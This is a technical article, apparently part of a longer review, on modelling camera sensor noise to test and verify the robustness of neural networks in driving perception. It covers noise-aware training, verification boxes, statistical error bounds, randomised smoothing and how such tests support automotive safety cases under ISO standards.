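Most of the variation in ImageNet-ES comes from exposure, since many settings make the picture far too dark or too bright. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing settings that give similar brightness. One test setting uses ISO 250, 1/4 second and f/9, and another uses ISO 16,000, 1/1,000 second and f/5. By calculation, the second picture is only about 17% darker, although the sensor collects 77 times less light and the relative shot noise is almost nine times as strong. Apart from screen flicker, the difference in accuracy should then be mainly due to noise.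 If a noise model is good, adding its noise to photographs taken at the first setting should give about the same classifier error rate as photographs taken at the second.

Photographs of a glowing screen don't show how light falls on real objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the objects are printed pictures, photographed under six lighting conditions, compared with two in ImageNet-ES. Neither dataset contains driving scenes or controls the sensor's temperature, so a carmaker would still have to photograph its own test scenes with its own camera.

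### Costs and the wrong disturbance

Building a noise model requires information that several companies may hold. The sensor manufacturer knows how an HDR sensor combines its readings, the camera supplier knows the ISP settings, and the carmaker knows where and when its cars will drive. If a supplier won't disclose the ISP, it could run the tester's noisy raw images through it and return the processed images.

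A new sensor requires a new calibration. After an ISP update, a tester with a raw noise model only has to reprocess the images, while a tester with a model fitted to finished pictures has to take new measurements. In both cases, the tester has to recheck the network's results.

The largest risk is spending this effort on a disturbance that matters less than others. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) added one simulated camera effect at a time to computer-generated training images and tested a car detector on real driving images. The detector's score rose by 6.5 percentage points with colour fringes from the lens, 5.1 with blur and 4.0 with sensor noise. The ranking could differ at night, but it suggests engineers should compare rough models of several disturbances before they refine one.

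Sensor noise can matter even when another disturbance is more obvious. *SynFog* (2024) reports an experiment with a network that removes fog from images before they reach a detector. Including sensor noise in the network's synthetic training images raised the detector's score from 69.5% to 71.5% on one set of real foggy images and from 54.7% to 55.5% on another.

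## Can noise models be used in training and in formal proofs?

Training a network with a camera noise model is about as easy as training with an L_p ball, and it takes less computation. Formal proofs are harder because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an engineer has to cut it off before a verifier can work with it. The simplest way is to limit the noise at each pixel, which produces a box, like an L_∞ ball. Verifiers work better with disturbances that depend on only one or two numbers, such as haze or a change in brightness. For a network that processes a whole camera frame, the practical guarantees are statistical.

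### Training with noise that depends on brightness

To train with noise, the developer draws new noise for an image each time the network receives it and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the noisy copy:

- minimise over the weights: average over images and noise draws of loss(noisy image)

Training with a noise model doesn't require a search for the worst case, so each weight update takes one gradient computation, compared with eight in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Because the noise is added before the images reach the network, the developer can add it to raw images, run them through the car's own ISP and train on the results without knowing how the ISP works.

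Gradients through the noise become useful when a developer wants to optimise something earlier in the chain, such as the exposure time, or to search for the most harmful noise. A simulated photon count has no usable gradient, because it is a whole number that jumps as the light increases. Developers can avoid this problem by writing the noisy value y as:

- y = x + σ(x) × z

Here x is the noise-free signal, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise at that signal, and z is drawn independently of x from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a fixed z, the noisy value is therefore a smooth function of x with slope 1 + σ′(x) × z, where σ′(x) is the rate at which σ changes with x. Backpropagation can therefore handle this step like any other layer. For example, a sensor with a read noise of 3 electrons has σ(x) = √(x + 9). At a signal of 100 electrons and z = 1.2,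 the noisy value is 112.5 electrons and the slope is about 1.06.

The formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian, which is less accurate in low light. At a mean of 10 electrons, Gaussian shot noise gives a physically impossible negative count in about 8 of 10,000 draws. Rounding to whole digital steps also blocks the gradient, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. A common solution is to round the image but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

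A differentiable image signal processor (ISP) is one that backpropagation can pass through. Developers can use it to tune ISP settings, such as denoising strength, together with the network's weights so that the network misses fewer pedestrians. Testers can use it to search for the noise in the raw image that does the most harm after processing. If the differentiable ISP only imitates the one in the car, both have to check their results on the real one.

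### A noise box scaled by brightness

To prove something about noise, an engineer needs a set of images with definite limits. One option is to allow each pixel value to change by up to k standard deviations of its own noise:

- |δ_i| ≤ k × σ(x_i) for every pixel value i

The engineer chooses k so that the noise rarely leaves the set. For the full colour frame from earlier, with its 6.2 million values, k has to be about 6.4 to keep the whole frame inside the set with 99.9% probability. A single Gaussian value exceeds 6.4 standard deviations about once in 6.4 billion draws. Multiplying that probability by the number of values gives an upper limit of just under 1 in 1,000 on the chance that any value leaves the set, even if the errors of different pixels are correlated. Image size has little effect on k, which is still 5.1 for a picture with only 3,072 values.

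The result is another box, but with wider limits where the noise is stronger. In the earlier daylight example, the limit is about 8 grey levels in white areas and 14 in nearly black ones, whereas an L_infinity ball would need 14 everywhere. Interval bound propagation and solver-based verifiers can use such a box without modification, because they already store a separate lower and upper limit for each input. In the night example, however, the limits are 38 to 45 grey levels. A box that large can contain pictures in which a faint pedestrian has disappeared, as the L_infinity ball of radius 40 did.

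The guarantee also remains pessimistic. In the two-pixel network, the pixel values of 120 and 64 would have noise of about 1.25 and 1.34 grey levels in daylight. The worst change in the box lowers the score of 9 by k × (0.5 × 1.25 + 1.5 × 1.34), so a verifier can prove the answer correct up to a k of about 3.4. Noise falls outside that box in about 1 of 770 pictures, so the proof can only guarantee an error rate below about 1 in 770. The true error rate is about 1 in 100,000. The gap is far larger for a camera frame. If a score depends equally on all 6.2 million values, the worst change in a box with k = 6.4 moves the score by about 16,000 times the standard deviation that noise causes in it.

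An engineer could define the box on the raw image and add the ISP to the network as extra layers. This works for averaging and white balance, which are linear, and for a tone curve replaced by short straight segments. This approach keeps the connection between neighbouring pixels but can make the box wider. In the earlier example, averaging 3 × 3 blocks reduced raw noise of 6 steps to 2, so a box on the averaged image allows changes of 6.4 × 2 = 12.8 steps. A box on the raw image allows the averaged image to change by 6.4 × 6 = 38.4 steps, because all nine errors in a block could reach their limits together. Requiring the noise to stay within both boxes would remove the most unrealistic of these cases.

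The value of 6.4 depends on the Gaussian distribution being accurate far beyond the range engineers normally check. A tester can avoid this assumption by recording a motionless scene. If none of 3,000 independent frames leaves the box, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 frame in 1,000 does. The recording takes 100 seconds at 30 frames per second. The result holds only for that scene, gain and temperature.

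### Disturbances with one or two settings

Verification is easier when all the pixels change together. Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou, a solver-based verifier, to handle uniform haze. The original picture and the haze colour are known, so in the haze formula given earlier every pixel value is a linear function of one unknown, the haze density h. The solver receives that formula for every pixel, the limits on h, the equations of the network, and the condition that a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. It either finds a density at which the network errs or proves that none exists. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the haze query has one unknown input value, compared with 3,072 for an L_infinity query.

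Darkening the two-pixel picture by a factor f changes its pixel values to 120f and 64f, so a proof has only one unknown. For f between 0.893 and 1, both ReLUs are positive and the score is 36f − 27. Below 0.893, h₁ is zero and the score is 92f − 77, which reaches zero at f = 0.837. The network is therefore correct for every darkening down to 84% of the original brightness. At 84%, the first pixel has changed by 19 grey levels, although a change of 4.5 levels in the worst direction is enough to cause an error.

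With so few unknowns, testing can be nearly as conclusive as a proof. Paterson and colleagues also searched for the critical haze density by testing individual densities, repeatedly halving the interval between one where the network answered correctly and one where it didn't. For all 30 images, this search gave the same value as the solver. Unlike the solver, though, it could miss an error at a low density if the network recovered at a higher one.

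They tested contrast and blur only by trying individual levels. Their contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, where ε is the strength of the change, so it is not linear in ε. If c stands for 1/(1 − ε), however, the same formula becomes:

- new value = 0.5 + c × (old value − 0.5), limited to the range from 0 to 1

This is linear in c, and ReLUs can express the limits at 0 and 1, so a solver could handle it. Blur is harder because the weights of the neighbouring pixels change nonlinearly with the blur's width. An engineer could divide the range of widths into short intervals, calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values in every interval, and verify the resulting thin boxes one by one.

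### The runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus applied similar encodings to an industrial prototype. They used Marabou to examine a network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and classified 85.3% of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus did not intend to use this version in its products.

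For brightness, the researchers added one input to the network and connected it to every pixel with a weight of 1, so its value brightens or darkens the whole picture. The original pixels can stay fixed, or they can vary within an L_infinity ball, which allows proofs that cover brightness and noise together. For contrast, one unknown factor multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed mean value. A solver for linear equations can't multiply two unknowns, so the researchers had to build a separate network for each picture and saw no immediate way to include noise. Adding the noise after the contrast change would be one way around this, and it matches the physical order if the light causes the contrast change.

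They reduced the number of verifier queries by using the fact that a network that errs in a small set also errs in every larger set that contains it, while a proof for a large set also covers every smaller set inside it. They arranged the combinations of noise and brightness in a grid and followed the border between proofs and errors. They deduced 59% of the answers without calling the verifier, compared with 62% for a binary search.

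The next table gives the share of correctly classified pictures for which Marabou proved that no error exists. The brightness and noise results cover the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and the contrast result covers all 1,145.

| Perturbation | Pictures with a proof |
|---|---|
| Brightness shift of up to 26 grey levels | 98% |
| Brightness shift of up to 128 grey levels | 87% |
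| Contrast change of up to 50% | 73% |
| L_infinity noise of up to 13 grey levels | 21% |
| L_infinity noise of up to 26 grey levels | 1% |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. With equal limits, the direction of this result was certain in advance, because the noise ball of radius 26 includes every brightness shift of up to 26 grey levels. Only the size of the difference is informative. Their "noise" is the worst change in an L_infinity ball rather than a random draw from a sensor model, so the table does not show that sensor noise would harm the classifier. The 21% of pictures proven robust at 13 grey levels is a lower limit, because Marabou found an error for 30% and reached no answer for the other 49%.

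### What current verifiers can handle

The verification competition VNN-COMP gives an idea of how far the tools have developed since. It attracted 13 tools in 2026, compared with the eight teams that Kaulen and colleagues counted in 2025. Ladner and colleagues describe these image tasks, among others:

| Task in 2026 | Input values | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 3,072 | Any change of up to 1 grey level |
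| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees |
| Object detection with a reduced YOLOv2 network | 8,112 | Limited changes to the image |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | Any change of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels |
| Photographs classified by VGG-16 | 150,528 | From one pixel to all pixels |

The organisers set these tasks, and a task's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it. Tools can at least attempt large networks such as VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The detection task is closer to driving, but it uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, with about 1/770 as many values as the full frame, and replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The network passes if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, so the property does not rule out additional false detections.

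The networks also have to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy. Kaulen trained classifiers with current methods for one of the 2026 tasks. On CIFAR-10, the two networks trained for an epsilon of 2 grey levels labelled 84% and 85% of clean images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the correct label for 66% and 60%. The two trained for an epsilon of 8 labelled about 57% of clean images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the correct label for about 35%. The verifier reached no answer in 5% of all cases, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

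A box for mild sensor noise is about this large, since noise of 1.5 grey levels and a k of 5.1 give limits of about 8 grey levels for a 32 by 32 pixel image. A proof for daylight noise is therefore conceivable for a small classifier that receives only a cropped traffic sign, but the classifier's guaranteed accuracy would probably be low. Such a proof looks out of reach for now for a detector that processes the whole frame.

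The type of perturbation is a smaller obstacle than the number of pixels. One of the 2026 tasks, on classifying sentences, already uses boxes with unequal sides, and a brightness-scaled noise box would also have unequal sides. The organisers also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of their file format that can express some nonlinear operations and linear relations between inputs. Engineers can use it to state a haze or brightness rule directly, instead of building the rule into the network as an extra layer.

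### Guarantees from random draws

If a proof is impossible, a tester can still count errors in random draws from the noise model. If the true error probability for an image is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 independent draws is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. A tester who sees no errors in 30,000 draws can therefore be 95% confident that the probability is below 1 in 10,000. This works for a network of any size and for any noise model, including one with an HDR sensor and the car's own ISP.

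The guarantee covers only that image and that noise model. If the model underestimates the noise on a hot sensor, the true error probability may be higher. A tester who draws noise once for each of 30,000 randomly chosen scenes bounds the average error probability over all such scenes, but a few scenes could still fail almost every time. An error probability of 1 in 10,000 is also high for a car, because at 30 frames per second it would mean an error about every five and a half minutes.

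Running a verifier on randomly drawn noise gives an error rate, not a proof of robustness. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues added random noise to the laser-scanner readings of a simulated parking system and ran the verifier Marabou 1,000 times for each noise level. They left proofs over ranges of input values for future work. In one test, the system chose a dangerous action in 11% of cases. At high noise levels, it often kept the car stationary.

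Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) developed a sampling method for perturbations with a few settings, such as rotation, colour changes or blur. Their program, *PRoA*, draws random settings until it can decide whether the error probability is below a tolerated level. Ordinary confidence limits become invalid if the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. PRoA therefore uses a wider limit that remains valid whenever the program stops:

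- margin of error = √[(0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n]

Here n is the number of draws and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. PRoA accepts the network for an image if the observed error rate plus this margin is no higher than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and a δ of 1 in 10 billion, it needed an average of about 2,400 to 10,000 draws per image for four ImageNet classifiers, which took 4 to 71 seconds.

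PRoA suits frequent errors better than rare ones, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. To confirm an error probability below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, it would need about 665 million error-free draws, whereas a test with a fixed number of draws needs 30,000.

In one experiment with CIFAR-10, PRoA accepted an ordinary network for 84% of images under random changes in brightness and contrast, but an adversarially trained one for only 36%. For blur, the figures were 3% and 19%. This agrees with the earlier finding that L_p training can improve robustness to blur and reduce robustness to contrast changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test a sensor noise model, but a tester could add one by randomly drawing the gain, temperature and noise instead of a rotation angle. These values would need to be drawn with realistic probabilities. The rotation test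 drew angles from a range of ±35 degrees, which does not represent a camera fixed to a car.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random draws to obtain a guarantee against every change in an L_2 ball. The software makes many copies of each image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation v to each copy, and outputs the label that the network chooses most often. If P_a is the probability of that label and P_b the probability of the runner-up, the output stays the same for any change with an L_2 length of up to:

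- radius = (v/2) × [Φ⁻¹(P_a) − Φ⁻¹(P_b)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 64 grey levels and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 64 × 2.33 ≈ 149 grey levels. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so it has to allow for sampling error.

The added noise does not model the sensor. The developer chooses its strength to balance accuracy against the size of the radius, and it is equally strong in bright and dark areas. The software adds it on top of the camera's own noise. The guarantee concerns deliberate changes, which usually have a much smaller L_2 norm than sensor noise. Sensor noise of 2 grey levels would probably still have little effect on the output, since it raises the total noise in each copy only from 64 to √(64² + 2²) ≈ 64.03 grey levels.

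*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to driving. A network recognises the weather or road surface from a camera image, and a control program converts the answer into a range of tyre grip and chooses a safe speed and steering. Some wrong answers are harmless. For example, a car that mistakes sunshine for rain drives more slowly. The paper therefore defines a set of safe answers for each condition and calculates the radius from the most likely answer outside that set.

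This can make the radius much larger. Suppose the model classifies 60% of the noisy copies of a picture taken in light rain as "light rain", 38% as "heavy rain" and 2% as "sunny". The ordinary radius is 0.28 × v, because "heavy rain" is the runner-up. If "heavy rain" counts as safe, the most likely dangerous answer is "sunny" and the radius is 1.15 × v.

On images from a driving simulator, an attack reduced the unprotected network's accuracy from 98.6% to zero and raised a measure of unstable driving from 0 to 200. Smoothing with v = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, reduced this measure to 6.4. Increasing v to 1 raised the average certified radius from 0.61 to 2.26, but the instability measure under attack also rose, to 25. If an attacker spread a change of 2.26 evenly over a full frame, each pixel value would change by only about 0.2 grey levels.

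For networks that estimate tyre grip as a number, Yang and colleagues use the median of the estimates from the noisy copies. An attack with an L_2 length of v can move this median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the original estimates, so the control program can plan for that whole range. The guarantee assumes that the median without an attack is within a known distance of the true grip, which smoothing can't show. The method also takes a lot of computation, since making 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at 30 frames per second would require 30,000 network runs per second.

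## Which perturbation model supports which safety claim?

A perturbation model supports a safety claim if it represents the disturbance the claim is about. An L_p ball suits claims about small changes an attacker makes to the digital image, and a calibrated noise model suits claims about sensor noise. Physical attacks, sensor faults and weather need their own models. Carmakers have to justify their choice of model themselves, because the main standards on AI robustness do not appear to prescribe one.

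### From a test result to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in defined conditions. Suppose a carmaker claims in its safety case that sensor noise makes its network miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on unlit roads. Its evidence is 5,000 images on which an attack found no error within an L_infinity radius of 2 grey levels. To connect this evidence to the claim, the carmaker would have to show that the 5,000 images represent unlit roads and that the camera's noise at night stays within 2 grey levels, which is unlikely given the earlier night example.

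Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*, express this connection as a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the input, such as how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and guarantees about the output, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. In words, their two conditions are:

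- claim: if the input meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantees with more than the required probability
- useful evidence: if the test score exceeds its target, the claim is true

Engineers can measure the test score, but they have to argue that a good score makes the claim true. Burton and colleagues, who work at Bosch and the University of York, divide this argument into four points. They judged two sources of evidence on each, an ordinary test dataset and a method that searches the neighbourhood of an image exhaustively for adversarial examples:

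| Point | Adversarial-robustness analysis | Test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to find faults | Finds sensitivity to the chosen perturbations | Measures overall performance but is poorly suited to finding robustness faults |
| Link to the required performance | Unclear | Direct, if the test data match the conditions of use |
| Representative sample | Covers the neighbourhood of each image, but depends on which images the tester chose | Probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare cases |
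| Extension to all inputs | No clear method | Limited by the size and make-up of the dataset |

These are reasoned judgements about one method, not measurements. Burton and colleagues also mention sensor noise as a possible cause of adversarial inputs, but they don't distinguish random noise from the worst change in a neighbourhood. The link is unclear largely because a worst-case result reveals little about the rate of noise-related errors.

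A calibrated noise test does better on the second point, because it estimates an error rate directly. It has the same weakness as the L_p test on the third point, because testing 10,000 noisy copies of a daytime picture doesn't measure performance on a dark street. Bloomfield and colleagues' objection that nobody can list all future images therefore applies to noise tests too.

### From a wrong output to a hazard

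A robustness test covers only part of the path from a disturbance to an accident. Abrecht and colleagues describe this path using terms from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. A triggering condition, such as a manipulated patch in the scene, exposes a weakness in the network. The network then misses a stop sign, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, its output is wrong but the car still stops.

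Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns", meaning sources of such weaknesses, in four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and the way developers evaluate them. Sensor noise and adversarial examples both come under brittleness, one of the concerns about network characteristics. A good robustness score does not address most of the other concerns. For example, a network may withstand noise perfectly and still classify the rider of an electric scooter as a pedestrian because its training data contained no scooters.

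Grouping noise and attacks makes sense as a description of the network's weakness, but Abrecht and colleagues also point out that different triggers can cause the same wrong output and need different countermeasures. A less noisy sensor would reduce misses on dark roads but would not stop someone from putting a patch on a sign.

### Using human vision as the limit

Researchers at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo have proposed using people's answers, rather than an arbitrary epsilon, to set the size of a perturbation. If a change does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the network's.

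In a first version of their method, Hu, Salay and colleagues used an image-quality formula to decide which changes people would notice (*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*). When they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 to a street scene, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean image. The formula classed noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067, but this limit is not usable as a requirement because the paper does not state the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit would be a standard deviation of about 66 grey levels, which anyone would notice. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be a quarter of a grey level, most of which would disappear in rounding.

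The second version relies on experiments with about 2,000 people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proceed as follows:

1. They alter photographs in eight ways, including noise, blur, frost and changes in brightness.
2. They show each picture for 200 milliseconds and ask whether it contains a car. Nobody sees two versions of the same picture.
3. They measure the visual change in each altered picture from 0 (none or invisible) to 1, using formulas for image quality.
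4. They find the visual change at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
5. They test a network on pictures altered by no more than this amount and require it to be at least as accurate as on the originals.

A second requirement asks only that the network keep its answer, right or wrong, so testers can check it without labelled images.

The limit for correct answers on ImageNet photographs was 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for random colour changes. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers therefore warn against applying limits from one kind of image to another. A carmaker would need a new experiment with pictures from its own camera.

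The pass criterion also needs work. Under noise, the image classifier ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.61. Hu and colleagues conclude that it violates the requirement, because they cannot be 95% confident that the loss is zero or less. But a loss this small could easily be chance, and a network whose accuracy truly did not change would fail their test 95% of the time. Allowing a loss of up to 1.5 points would solve this problem, and ResNet50 would then pass. The requirement also limits only the change in accuracy. In the paper's illustration, a network that labels only a third of the pictures correctly passes because it does equally badly on the originals. A safety case would also need an absolute limit on errors.

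Recognising one car in a photograph is far easier to define than finding every pedestrian in a street, and the experiment leaves out changes over time, such as flickering noise in a video. Its limits also do not indicate how often a camera produces such images. The rule does not require the network to succeed where people fail, so if a camera is so noisy at night that nobody can find the pedestrian in its picture, the network meets the requirement even though the car may hit the pedestrian. Human performance can therefore help define a fair test of the network, but the carmaker has to show separately that the camera is good enough.

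### Standards and regulation

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur even though no component is broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm performs poorly in certain conditions. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it requires carmakers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. A carmaker that relies on an L_p score therefore has to convert that score into an estimate of risk on the road.

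In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compare nine standards, technical reports and laws. They report that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, the most comprehensive on risks from machine learning. It treats robustness as a property of the model and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation. The paper does not mention any of the nine documents prescribing a norm, radius or noise model, but its descriptions are too brief to rule this out.

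The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is more specific about method. It covers the use of formal methods to prove robustness. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and the domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. Neither definition names a norm or a noise model. In the introduction's example, a network labels a picture "car", and the question is whether changing an arbitrary pixel could alter the label. The change to that pixel can be any size, so the example resembles neither sensor noise nor a small L_infinity ball. The 2022 draft included both natural and adversarial changes, with random noise in medical images as an example of a natural one.

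The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but it exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of its direct obligations. Pavlitska and colleagues don't include any vehicle-approval regulations in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether any of these regulations sets a numerical robustness test. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI regulation varies widely around the world, so a carmaker may need different evidence for different markets. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues also judge that engineers can't yet expect formal safety proofs for complex AI systems.

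Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining two established forms of risk analysis. Safety engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether a driver could still control it. Security engineers rate a threat by its impact and how feasible the attack is. A probabilistic test of sensor noise therefore fits the safety analysis, and a worst-case search limited to what the attacker can do fits the security analysis.

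### Matching the test to the claim

The table below applies this distinction to five causes of failure. Each claim is that the disturbance will not make the car miss a relevant object or act dangerously more often than the safety case allows.

| Cause of failure | Fitting perturbation model | Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the digital image | L_infinity or L_2 ball, including one pattern added to every frame | Strong attacks, and formal verification for small networks | An attacker may exceed epsilon or replace the whole image |
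| Physical attack on the scene | Changes limited to a surface or light source, seen from many distances and angles and in varied light | Worst-case search in simulation, then controlled trials | An attacker may use a kind of change that the tester left out |
| Sensor noise within specification | Calibrated distribution for each light level, gain and temperature, added before the ISP | Random draws, with separate error rates for each condition | The noise model may be wrong, and very rare errors are hard to count |
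| Sensor fault | List of faults, such as stuck pixels, missing rows and frozen frames | Insertion of each fault, including a check that the car detects it | Unlisted faults and combinations of faults |
| Weather | Models of fog, rain and glare with measurable settings, plus real recordings | Tests across the range of severity, then closed-loop tests | Simulated weather may look wrong, and its frequency varies by region |

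A person who changes the scene can't alter the digital image directly, so an L_p ball is a poor model of a physical attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks that rely on altered surfaces, misleading objects or light. These attacks may change a small part of the image by a large, clearly visible amount, and they have to work while the car approaches. A small L_infinity ball excludes most of them, and a large one has the drawbacks described earlier.

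Burton and colleagues' contract helps separate noise from faults. The camera supplier can guarantee a maximum noise level at each light level, gain and temperature, measured with the methods of the IEEE image quality standard. The network's developer then guarantees a maximum miss rate for any camera within those limits. A camera that exceeds them has a fault, and the car needs a way to detect it. Without these limits, the noise claim has no clear boundary, because a tester can always find a noise level at which the network fails.

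The safety case should also include the likeliest combinations of causes, such as a noisy sensor behind a wet windscreen.

### One failure in a million frames

Suppose a requirement limits the probability of a failure to one in a million per frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames per hour, so the expected number of failures is 0.108 per hour, or about one every nine hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive one hour a day, that would be 10,800 failed frames a day.

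If frames were independent, nearly all of these failures would last a single frame, and the chance of 30 failures in a row, starting at a given frame, would be 1 in 10^180. But successive frames show almost the same scene. Shot noise changes from frame to frame, while the pedestrian's dark coat, the dirt on the lens and the fixed pattern of a hot sensor remain. A network that misses the pedestrian in one frame is therefore much more likely than usual to miss them in the next.

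The average number of failed frames per hour stays the same when failures cluster, but they form fewer and longer episodes:

| Average length of an episode | Average time between episodes | Distance driven in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 9 hours | 0.5 m |
| 10 frames | 93 hours | 5 m |
| 30 frames | 278 hours | 14 m |

The distance a car travels during a perception failure depends on how long the failure lasts. One missed frame is often harmless, because tracking software can estimate the pedestrian's position from earlier frames and the car moves only half a metre before the next one. A one-second gap in detection may use up the distance the car needs to brake. But even one missed frame can matter when a child steps out from behind a van, because the tracker has no earlier detections to use. A false obstacle in a single frame could also cause sudden braking if the software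 reacts at once.

A more useful requirement would limit how often the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path for more than, say, ten consecutive frames. Testing it requires video with realistic noise, and closed-loop tests can then show whether the misses change the car's path.

Dependence between frames also weakens the statistical evidence. To confirm a failure probability below one in a million per frame with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 million independent frames without a failure. A camera records that many frames in 28 hours, but if the recording consists of 10-second scenes, it contains only 10,000 different scenes. If the system passes all of them, the tester can conclude with the same confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 scenes contain a failure. Testing the same scenes with more noise samples would not change this limit.

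### L_p tests as a screen

Even if an L_p test can't support a claim about noise, a developer could use it to find weak networks before testing them with a camera model. It requires no sensor data, can reveal faults that an ordinary test dataset misses, and is easy to repeat. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete, so developers need checks they can run after every update. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that the L_2 norm is the better choice for independent noise.

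The first argument against gradient-based attacks is the computation they require. A 20-step attack needs 20 gradient computations per image, each taking roughly as much work as three ordinary runs of the network. With the same computation, a tester could run the network on about 60 noisy copies of the image. Like the attack, plain Gaussian noise needs no camera, and its result is closer to the question of interest.

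Screening networks by L_p score can also reject the wrong one, because adversarial training improved L_p scores in the earlier experiments but often reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Requiring a certain L_p score gives developers a reason to train for it, which makes the score a poorer guide to other aspects of performance.

The objections rule out using an L_p score as a pass mark for sensor noise, but they are weaker against using it as a warning. A developer can run the same L_2 attack on the same images after each update and use noise tests to investigate any sudden drop in the score. New versions should still go through those tests when the score is stable. L_infinity attacks remain necessary wherever the safety case includes tampering with the digital image.
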